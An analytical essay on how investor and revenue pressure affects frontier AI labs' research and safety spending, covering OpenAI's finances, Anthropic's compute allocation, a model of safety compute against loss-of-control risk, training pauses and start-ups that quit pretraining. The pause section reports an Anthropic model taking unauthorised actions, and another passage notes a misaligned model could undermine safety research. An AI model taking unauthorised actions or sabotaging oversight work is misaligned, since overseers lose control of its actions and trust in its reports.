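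### More than $100 billion in cash and a funding round it couldn't fill

OpenAI's spending grew much faster than it had planned. It burned $8 billion in 2025 and $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By December it expected to burn $45 billion that year, about 80 percent more than its February forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The main causes were computing contracts and hardware development, including a custom chip and a consumer device.

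OpenAI still had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, 杨 reported, so it was not about to run out of money. If it burned $45 billion a year, $100 billion would last about 27 months. But most of the spending came after March. Without the first quarter, the forecast implies a burn of about $4.6 billion a month, or a runway of just under 22 months.

OpenAI was nevertheless having trouble raising more money. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. When demand fell short, it cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, then gave investors more time. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it had secured about $11 billion by early December. The missing $9 billion would cover only about two months of cash burn at the recent rate, so the round mattered more as a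 sign of what investors thought the company was worth just before it planned to list.

Investors complained that OpenAI's accounts were opaque and that it was burning cash too quickly, according to Financial Times reporting recounted in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). They could also compare it with Anthropic, which had just listed. In the third quarter OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion, while Anthropic lost $567 million. An investor in both companies said they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another", as quoted in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). But the market for AI shares had also fallen, so some of OpenAI's difficulty was financing risk that it could not have removed by changing its research.

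Revenue was the more serious problem. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the amount it would earn in a year if sales stayed the same. This was nearly 20 percent below its internal target and little changed from two months earlier. *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) links the weak sales to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI had released in September. OpenAI answered that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising business was growing quickly.

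OpenAI had told investors to expect revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, more than double the November rate. It also expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030, according to a July presentation that Dina describes. Its cash could not cover that, so it would have to raise or borrow more money even if it met its revenue forecasts. A disappointing model could therefore reduce sales and make the next large sale of shares harder, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to put compute into its main models.

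### Altman's case for staying private

In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. He told Fortune that OpenAI had a lot to do, including "what is going to be required for safety and alignment" (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). He argued that the company had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

The argument is reasonable, because public shareholders could sell the same day if OpenAI delayed a model to make it safer. Bernstein also found that companies' own research became more conventional after they listed, which supports the idea that public investors change what a company does.

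But OpenAI had a financial reason to delay the listing before Altman cited safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal had reported months earlier that the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, was worried about missed revenue targets and heavy spending commitments, and had privately suggested waiting until 2027. In August, Friar told staff that the listing would happen in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Altman gave his explanation a few weeks later, when public fear of AI disasters had risen sharply, according to *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026).

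The delay was also short. *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in June to expect a listing "within the next year". By December OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027. Meanwhile it was asking its shareholders for up to $20 billion, so although staying private protected it from daily trading in its shares, it still depended on investors who could decline to buy more.

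Altman may have been sincere about safety and still have welcomed the extra time to improve OpenAI's finances. His case would be more convincing if the company pointed to a costly safety decision it made in those months that public shareholders would probably have opposed.

### Brockman's memo

On December 3, 2026, the day the Wall Street Journal reported the missed revenue target, Brockman sent staff a memo about how OpenAI would prepare for the listing. By then he was running the company's daily operations, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Bloomberg obtained the memo, and *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarises it.

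Brockman replaced weekly users with "time-discounted revenue" as the company's main measure. He called weekly users a "proxy metric" because turning them into revenue took a second step. He asked staff to consider a project's direct effect on revenue before starting it. He also wrote that "two years is an eternity in AI" and that most projects should aim for about six months.

He made exceptions for some long-term bets. OpenAI would keep its general reasoning models at the frontier and continue using AI to develop drugs. He said the reasoning models were important to revenue over the next two years, so that exception partly follows the new rule. Drug development is a clearer exception, since a new drug usually takes many years to reach patients.

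The memo is unusually good evidence that investors were influencing how OpenAI chose its projects. Brockman wrote it for staff while the change was happening, and he explicitly linked the new measure to the "increasing scrutiny" that a public company faces. It is stronger evidence than his private notes from 2017, which were not instructions to anyone.

Brockman's instruction to staff is also limited as evidence. He sent it too late to explain Tworek's departure or the end of Sora, and it doesn't show which projects managers later stopped. His remark about two years being an eternity is partly a claim about technology. If AI changes as fast as he expects, many two-year projects will be out of date before they finish, regardless of who owns the company.

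### How discounting treats slow projects

Discounting converts future money into its value today. If a project will bring in revenue R after t years, and the company discounts future money at a rate r per year, that revenue is worth R/(1+r)^t today. A high rate means the company puts little value on money it has to wait for.

Suppose OpenAI can choose between a project that brings in $1 billion in six months and one that brings in $4 billion in four years. OpenAI hasn't published its discount rate, so the rates here are only illustrative.

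| Discount rate per year | $1 billion in six months is worth today | $4 billion in four years is worth today |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.91 billion | $1.93 billion |
| 41% | $0.84 billion | $1.01 billion |
| 100% | $0.71 billion | $0.25 billion |

The slow project is worth more than twice as much as the fast one at a rate of 20 percent, the same at about 49 percent, and about a third as much at 100 percent.

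The 41 percent rate in the middle row roughly halves the value of money for every two years of waiting. Even with so steep a discount, the slow project comes out ahead, so Brockman's measure doesn't by itself require six-month projects. In principle, it penalizes slow research less than a quarterly sales target would, because it gives some weight to revenue that is years away.

His preference for six months makes sense if OpenAI's discount rate is very high or if its leaders doubt that slow projects will succeed. At a 20 percent discount rate, the slow project is worth less than a guaranteed $1 billion if its chance of success is below about 47 percent. Many research projects have worse odds. An unproven method like Tworek's could lose this comparison even if its eventual payoff were large.

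The measure also counts revenue without subtracting costs. A project that earns $1 billion scores the same whether it uses $100 million or $900 million of compute. Brockman addressed this by writing that efficiency drives revenue, because compute that OpenAI saves can go to "revenue-generating purposes". Researchers who make models cheaper to run should therefore do well under the new measure, even if their work doesn't bring in revenue directly.

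### Safety research with no direct revenue

If a safety project brings in no revenue, R is zero and so is the project's value, at any discount rate.

Much safety research does affect revenue, however. Businesses won't give an AI agent access to their systems if they fear it will delete files or leak secrets, so work that prevents this helps OpenAI sell agents. Safety research can also prevent losses. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an accident in two years will cost OpenAI $20 billion in sales, and a project would halve that chance. The project would save an expected $1 billion, worth $0.69 billion today at a discount rate of 20 percent, which compares well with many products.

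The chance of the accident and how far the project would reduce it are both hard to estimate, and reasonable people could disagree about each by a factor of ten. A product manager can usually forecast sales with better evidence. The safety project would also affect revenue only indirectly, which is what Brockman disliked about weekly user numbers. The calculation leaves out any harm to other people that doesn't drive customers away from OpenAI.

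The measure should therefore favour safety research that customers will pay for soon over research on much more capable future models. The alignment work for which OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute in 2023 had a four-year plan and no product, so it would need an exception under Brockman's guidance.

OpenAI's leaders could make an exception for safety research. They may already fund it from a separate budget that the new measure doesn't affect, and the exception for drug development shows that they will protect some slow work. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Brockman also told staff to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission". A safety researcher could quote that line when asking for compute. But the press accounts of the memo mention no exception for safety research, and a general appeal to the mission gives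 a researcher less to rely on than a separate budget would.

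## Anthropic: safety research paid for by a commercial business

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after it took its first $1 billion from Microsoft. Contrary Research, a site run by an investment firm, reports that many people at OpenAI feared "industrial capture", including Jack Clark and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei attributes the split to concerns about safety. Anthropic has since taken far larger sums from Amazon and Google, and in November 2026 it sold shares to the public.

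### The founding argument

Anthropic's case for selling AI starts from the need to do safety research on the most capable models. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in these models, and nobody can be sure that an alignment method works on them without trying it. Training them costs more than donors usually give, so a lab that wants to do this research needs investors, who want to see revenue.

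Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that if one successful company adopts a responsible practice, others will copy it to compete for staff and customers. He calls this the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field.

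The argument supports having a strong model more clearly than having the strongest one. Researchers can learn a lot about alignment from a model a few months behind the best, and Amodei writes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent when a lab is behind. But researchers at that lab would be late to study any behaviour that first appears in a rival's newer model.

### The criticism that revenue sets the agenda

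A critic can accept that safety research needs frontier models and still think that paying for it with a commercial business is self-defeating. The company has to win customers this year to pay for next year's model, which will cost even more. So it does the safety research that improves its product and postpones research that would slow the product until the company is secure enough to do it. It may never be that secure, because its rivals are growing too. This can happen even if everyone at the company is sincere about safety.

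The Tech Trenches newsletter article *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes a harsher version of the criticism, arguing that "responsible AI company" was always a market position and that Anthropic was growing too fast to maintain it.

The founding argument is also hard to test, because Anthropic can defend almost any profitable decision as a way to pay for safety. The useful tests are cases where safety and revenue conflict. Amodei replies to critics that Anthropic has often chosen safety in such cases and has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead".

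In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to permit every lawful use of its models. The disputed uses included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and courts have since disagreed about whether it could do so. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all.

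Anthropic could have avoided that cost by agreeing, so the case counts against the claim that it keeps only promises that cost it little. But the dispute was about what customers may do with finished models, so it is little evidence of which research the company funds.

### Cash, commitments and one pool of compute

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing gives outsiders a much better view of its finances than they had before. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised, so it had used up only about $10 billion. In the first half of 2026 it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent, and at that rate its runway is unlimited. Its reported loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, which used no cash.

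Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, about six times the cash it had. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion amounts to about $67 billion a year. This comparison is rough because the contracts have different lengths, but it suggests that Anthropic depends more on its customers increasing their spending each year than on persuading investors to pay for another year of research.

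Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion it had spent in the same months of 2025, according to the filing cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users of Claude.

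In the filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". It moves chips between research, customers and internal work as needed, and plans their use "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Managers can therefore increase or cut a safety project's compute within days, and no outsider would see the change in the accounts.

### How much goes to safety research

Anthropic doesn't appear to disclose its spending on safety research separately in the filing, so Gan took a figure from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post that proposed ways for labs to report how they use compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6 percent of research and development compute between July 13 and July 20.

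The filing and the post together give a rough dollar estimate. If 73 percent of the $5.56 billion went to research and 6 percent of that went to safety, Anthropic was spending about $240 million a quarter on compute for safety, not counting salaries. The actual figure could be lower, since some of the 73 percent served free users, or higher, since 73 percent is a minimum.

One week is a small sample, and Gan notes that it relied on "best-effort" labels. Some of the work can serve both safety and capability. Safety research may also need more people and fewer chips than capability research, so its share of compute could understate the company's effort on safety.

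Still, 6 percent is far below the 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, cited by Gan, that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. It is also less than a third of the 20 percent that OpenAI promised for aligning superintelligence, although OpenAI's percentage was of the compute it had secured by a certain date. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic published a number that outsiders can compare with later ones.

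### Who can overrule a decision that costs money

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this means it has to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty gives directors a legal defence if they spend money on safety that earns no return. But it doesn't require them to spend any particular amount, and directors who favoured profit could also say they had struck a balance.

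The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board and can remove the directors it elects. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The seven founders hold their majority of the other votes jointly, through one special share. Strategic business partners hold most of the shares that Anthropic has issued without ordinary voting rights. They can't use these shares to vote for a change in research, though a supplier could still withhold chips.

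Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders' own views therefore matter a great deal. Employees also own shares, so a fall in the share price would hurt morale and hiring even if no outsider could vote.

Anthropic warns investors in unusually strong terms of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan reports, and says some people inside the company share that worry. It also says its models increasingly carry out its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

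Anthropic is less forthcoming about what safety might cost shareholders. It discloses that it has delayed releases and initially limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep up. But Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it, because it wants to look as much like a normal business as possible. If he is right, the need to sell shares affected how Anthropic described its priorities, though perhaps not the priorities themselves.

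### Gan's model of where safety compute should come from

More compute for safety research has to come from either customers or capability research. Gan's model compares the two. A lab gives a share x of its compute to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers, and the shares sum to one:

x + s + i = 1

The reference split is 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. With that split, the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. Its total compute doubles every six months.

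Progress in capability is proportional to the square root of the compute spent on it, so halving the research share slows progress by about 29 percent. Because total compute keeps growing, the lab finishes only four months later, in month 22 instead of month 18.

Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of this knowledge comes without dedicated compute, for example from studying models already in use. The rest grows with the square root of the safety share. Relative to the reference split, the lab learns at the rate

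y = ½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05)

so tripling the safety share from 5 to 15 percent speeds up learning by only about 37 percent.

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan assumes that its probability is 75 percent at the reference split, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also set the productivity of safety research to fit another judgment in the same example.

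A regulator then chooses the split that minimises the risk without taking too much from customers. In the main case, customers can lose up to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. That value is proportional to the square root of their compute, so their share of compute can fall to 0.45 × 0.885², or about 35.2 percent.

| How customers pay for safety | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
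|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference split | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Same cut throughout | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Larger cut, early only | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Cut that shrinks over twelve stages | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51.0% |

Spending on safety research works better early because what the lab learns protects against all later risks. The lab also has less compute and weaker models at that stage, so customers lose less.

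The fall from 75 to 51 percent looks large partly because the model assumes a high initial risk. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the danger added up over the whole period. The best plan cuts H by about half, from 1.39 to 0.71. If the initial risk is 25 percent, the same approach also cuts H by about half, and the probability falls to 14 percent.

Halving the danger depends on safety research being as productive as Gan assumes and on the danger ending once the lab has built its most capable system. In a variant where the danger continues, a fixed split with the same limit on customers' losses leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent.

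### The 63.5 percent threshold

In the table, all the compute for extra safety research comes from compute that would otherwise serve customers. If it comes from capability research instead, each new level of capability arrives later, and the lab has more time to learn how to make it safe. At the constant split in the table, moving a unit of compute from capability research to safety research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than moving a unit from customers.

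But slowing capability research also hurts customers. They have to wait longer for better models and for the chips that the research will free up when it finishes. How much the wait for chips hurts them depends on how many of those chips can serve customers.

Gan finds that where a lab should get compute for safety research depends on how much of its total compute customers could use after capability research ends. If that share is above 63.5 percent, taking the compute only from customers now gives more safety for each unit of service they lose. If it is below 63.5 percent, some of the compute should come from capability research too. When every freed chip can serve customers, their share rises to 95 percent, so the compute should come from customers. When chips built for training can't serve customers at all, their share stays at 45 percent, so capability research should also give up compute.

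The threshold is sensitive to a judgment about how customers value the service. If an extra chip adds much less value for customers who already have many, the threshold rises above 100 percent, and capability research should pay off regardless of what happens to its chips later.

### What Gan infers from Anthropic's accounts

The answer also depends on how a lab initially splits its compute. If capability research already gets most of it, losing one percentage point delays that research less. Gan calculates that when capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, the compute for extra safety research should come from that share, regardless of how many chips customers could use later.

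In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from the company's accounts that it should slow capability research to fund more safety research.

That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The 73 percent includes free users, internal use and safety research. If safety took 6 percent of it, or about 4 points, free users and internal use would need only about 5 more points to bring capability research below 64 percent. The 73 percent is a minimum, though, so the true share could be higher. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) puts capability research at 64 percent in an example of what a lab might disclose, with 4 percent for other research and 19 percent for customers. The 2025 accounts count against that conclusion, since only 62 percent of spending certainly went to something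 other than paying customers.

Gan also infers that Anthropic seems to sell less compute than customers would buy so that it can keep some for research. Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply and that it is "first and foremost a research lab". Amodei told Patel that demand sets the split between research and customers, but if Gan is right, Anthropic sets at least part of it by turning away sales.

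A lab in urgent need of cash couldn't do that for long. Anthropic can afford to put research ahead of revenue, but in that July week it used only about 6 percent of its research compute for safety. Competition with other labs and Anthropic's plan to automate AI research explain the other 94 percent better than investors' impatience does, since selling more to customers would have brought in money sooner than that research would. A critic could reply that investors value Anthropic because they expect it to keep its lead, so pressure from competitors and pressure from investors lead to the same choices.

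Gan can say where a regulator should take compute from, but not whether a lab with investors would agree to give it up. The model has only one lab, with no shareholders and no aims of its own, and it represents the lab's rivals as a fixed limit on delay.

### Changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, it promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. Keeping that promise could have been very expensive, so it was a good test of whether Anthropic would put safety ahead of revenue.

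In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to stop regardless of what other companies did. It argued that if a careful company stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports.

Tech Trenches describes the change as the loss of Anthropic's last binding commitment, and says the company then raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, filed to go public and warned that the technology might be getting too dangerous. This sequence is weak evidence that fundraising drove the change, because Anthropic raises money so often. The company's stated reason was competition, which would have been just as strong if a single patient donor had funded all its work.

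The revision supports part of the criticism. Anthropic removed an expensive promise as the chance of having to keep it grew, and its reason for doing so applies whenever a rival is close behind. It also refused the Pentagon's terms in the same month, so it was not abandoning every costly position. Anthropic lost some customers by refusing the Pentagon, but with an open-ended pause it could have lost its place at the frontier, on which its founding argument depends.

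Anthropic kept changing the policy after February. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons. It also lists changes to what the company may redact and how it reviews the reports.

The threshold for automating AI research matters most to the business, whose plan, as Mowshowitz reads the filing, depends on that automation. If so, the company needs to reach this capability and also decides when reaching it calls for stronger safeguards. A company that can change its own thresholds is less tightly bound by them than it would be by a law or a contract. Thresholds do need updating as researchers learn more, though, and a new one can be stricter than the old.

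### The pause in the summer of 2026

Anthropic did stop some training later that year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that it halted work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions.

According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

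Pausing product work less than three months before filing to sell shares was costly, but another incident during the sale would probably have cost more. A company that cared only about money might therefore have done the same. The pause is better evidence that Anthropic can reassign staff quickly than that it will give up revenue for safety.

### The delay of the next model

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*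 (Rojas, 2026).

This delay is a cleaner test than the summer's pause because nothing forced Anthropic to act. The company had been listed for less than two weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Altman had argued that a listed company would find such decisions harder, but Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have decided that the delay would cost the company little, or that a careful company was less likely to have a disaster. One day's trading doesn't show how they would react to a year-long delay.

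Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half the lead. But Anthropic paused only one training run. Its researchers kept experimenting, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one started in November could have.

That is why the AI Futures Project thinks the delay will have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the group's median estimate of the postponement as 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates it. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects that if the company kept this up while AI took over more and more research, it would postpone the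 full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

The financial cost of the delay is also uncertain. If the new model would raise sales by a fifth from their third-quarter level, delaying its release by the full six weeks would postpone about $1.6 billion of revenue. If better methods make up most of that time, the delay would be two or three days and would postpone about $90 million. Anthropic can afford either, and it can use the idle chips for other research or for waiting customers.

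One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one set of training runs and would have spent the time refining those models anyway. Another answered that staff would probably expose a fake pause. The transfer of more than 100 people suggests that Anthropic did more than relabel a gap already in its schedule, but only its internal plans from before November could confirm this.

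Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This could cost more than the training delay, because the company has already paid to develop the models and earns less from them while most customers can't buy them.

Amodei said the company could delay training further if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A second delay would be a harder test because rivals would have had time to catch up, and Anthropic would have to tell its new shareholders that it didn't know when the next model would be ready.

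## Start-ups that stopped training their own large models

Anthropic could put off training its next model because it had the cash to start in January. Six start-ups that had hoped to compete at the frontier gave up training their own large models between March 2024 and April 2025: Adept, Inflection and Character.AI in the United States, Aleph Alpha in Germany, and 01.AI and Baichuan in China. None closed at that point. They kept or found something to sell and cut back or dropped pretraining.

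### Why each round has to be larger than the last

A lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep training new models, and each usually costs more than the last. Investors pay for a new model before it exists, so they judge the lab by the model it already has. Suppose the first model costs $50 million, each later one costs four times as much as the one before it, and the lab pays for all of them by selling shares.

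| Model | Cost | Valuation at which the lab sells 20 percent | Share sold if the valuation only doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50 million | $250 million | 20% |
| Second | $200 million | $1 billion | 40% |
| Third | $800 million | $4 billion | 80% |

The founders still own about half the company after three rounds if its valuation keeps up with costs, but less than 10 percent if the valuation only doubles each round. In the second case, the company would be worth $2 billion when the fourth model would cost $3.2 billion, so it could not pay for the model by selling shares.

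Revenue can break this pattern, as it did for Anthropic, but a young lab has little of it. By the time the lab needs more money, richer rivals have also released better models, so its own looks less impressive.

A lab can give up pretraining while it still has plenty of cash. If its managers doubt they can pay for the next model, they have less reason to spend money on the current one. They also have a reason to look for a buyer early, because a start-up gets a worse price once its money is running out, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf showed.

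### Adept

David Luan, who had run research and engineering at OpenAI, founded Adept in 2022 with other researchers from OpenAI and Google to build an agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating ordinary business software. In March 2023 Adept announced that it had raised $350 million. *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say* (Garfinkle and Goldman, 2024) cites a Forbes report that valued the company at $1 billion or more. At that valuation, the investors received at most about 35 percent of the company. To raise four times as much in the next round for the same share, Adept would have needed a valuation of about $4 billion.

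Adept had little to justify such a price. It had given an impressive demonstration in 2022 but struggled to win major customers. Two of its founders had left late that year to start a company with a similar idea. By May 2024, Adept was exploring a sale to or partnership with companies including Meta.

In June 2024 Amazon hired Luan and four other co-founders and licensed Adept's technology. Adept wrote in a blog post, quoted by GeekWire, that building both general intelligence and a product for businesses "would've required spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". It said it would focus on agents instead, using the models it already had.

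Adept provides the most direct evidence of the six companies, because it named fundraising as a reason at the time. But it said that raising the money would take too much attention, not that it couldn't raise it. It also said this in a public announcement, where a company would rather blame fundraising than a lack of customers.

Luan gave a fuller account in August 2025 to the journalist Alex Heath, in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*. He said one of the biggest reasons for the move was that he expected the cost of compute and talent to keep rising. He thought each of the main remaining research problems would need a "two-digit billion-dollar" cluster, meaning at least $10 billion. By his count, Adept had raised $450 million in total, less than a twentieth of that. He could have kept Adept going by selling small models or helping businesses use other companies' models, but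 neither appealed to him. By then he worked for Amazon and had reason to praise spending on Amazon's scale, though his account fits what Adept said in 2024.

Adept's investors would roughly recover the $414 million they had put in, according to Semafor's *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (2024). Adept would receive about $25 million. Semafor estimated that a third of the staff stayed, while Amazon told GeekWire that about 20 people did, out of a workforce of around 100.

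Adept comes close to the most convincing kind of case, in which a lab says it can't afford to continue and a richer one finishes the work. Amazon built a new research lab in San Francisco around Adept's team and in March 2025 released Nova Act, a model that operates a web browser. GeekWire reported that customers including Hertz adopted it. The case is weaker because Adept had few large customers, so its work may not have been going well before the sale.

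Amazon's funding did not keep the Adept team together either. Luan left in February 2026, after three of the other four co-founders had already gone. In July, Amazon closed the San Francisco site during a round of layoffs. GeekWire reports that Nova Act remained on sale and that Amazon's research on frontier models continued under Pieter Abbeel, who had joined from a robotics start-up. The Adept researchers no longer had to raise money, but their lab now depended on the plans of a parent company that also invested in Anthropic and sold Anthropic's models.

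### 01.AI

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China, founded 01.AI in March 2023. The company raised money at a $1 billion valuation later that year, according to Osawa and Yang's *Chinese VC and AI Founder Predicts Shakeout in China's AI Sector*.

In October 2024 Lee told TMTPost (2024) that "financing and chips will not be a problem" for China's six leading model start-ups, provided they had the talent and determination to do pretraining. He expected high costs to reduce the number of companies that tried.

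Two months later 01.AI laid off all its pretraining and infrastructure teams, according to a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, summarised by TechNode (2025). Alibaba, one of 01.AI's main investors, then made offers to the staff. Sources told Yicai that Alibaba's cloud business had agreed a price for a pretraining team of about 60 people, but Lee denied any sale (Yicai Global, *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team*). He described a joint laboratory led by Alibaba and said 01.AI still had a small training team of its own. In January 2025 he announced that the company would stop pretraining models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and make smaller, faster ones that it could sell, TechNode reported.

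Only one of Lee's two reasons was about running out of money. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, he said that start-ups had to allocate every dollar carefully and that buying more GPUs to train large models "isn't the way forward for survival". 01.AI's revenue in 2024 was a little over 100 million yuan, or about $14 million. Axios later put the cost of training a frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Even the low end of that range is many times 01.AI's revenue, though some Chinese labs trained models for less.

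In another interview, reposted by Longport, Lee said no company should insist on pretraining once its results were no better than open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. That would be a good reason to stop even with unlimited runway. If 36Kr's dates are right, 01.AI dismissed its teams in December 2024, a month before the Chinese lab DeepSeek unsettled the industry with a cheap and capable model, so the reaction to that model could not have prompted the dismissals.

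01.AI then built its business on DeepSeek's models. According to The Decoder, Lee expected revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to match that of all of 2024, but the company was not yet profitable. By March he was calling it "courageous" for a start-up to invest in its own models, The News International reported.

His change of tone since October could mean that he had changed his mind. It could also mean that he had been more optimistic in public than in private, because a founder who may need another funding round can hardly tell an interviewer that he might not get it.

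### Models that didn't win enough customers

A simpler explanation than money is that these companies' models or products weren't good enough. The best support for this is Inflection, which made Pi, a free chatbot designed to be friendly and emotionally intelligent. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, which brought its total to $1.5 billion and valued it at $4 billion, according to press reports cited by Solis (2024). Nine months later, Microsoft hired almost the entire team, including the chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. Inflection had about 70 employees, so unless it had spent very heavily on compute, it was probably not about to run out of cash.

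Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the deal using both companies' internal documents. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), it concluded that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was about as capable and accurate as many rivals. But Pi had a very small share of British visits to chatbot sites and, unlike many competitors, had not managed to increase or keep its users. Businesses that considered Inflection's models saw nothing that made them more attractive than established suppliers' models.

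Pi's problem therefore seems to have been a lack of users more than a weak model, so a larger training run might not have solved it. Money still mattered. The CMA also heard that the deal let the team continue its work with "the necessary financial resources available within Microsoft". The remaining company turned to business customers under a new chief executive and announced in August 2024 that it would limit use of Pi.

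Aleph Alpha had raised more than $500 million in 2023, according to The Decoder, but in September 2024 it shifted its focus to PhariaAI, software that helps businesses and governments use AI. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, attributed the change to poor returns and the expensive contest for computing power. "Just having a European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," he said in an interview published by Fortune (2024). Others close to the company told reporters that slow decisions had held it back, which more money would not have fixed. Aleph Alpha did not stop training models entirely, since PhariaAI came with two new ones of 7 billion parameters each, which is small for a language model.

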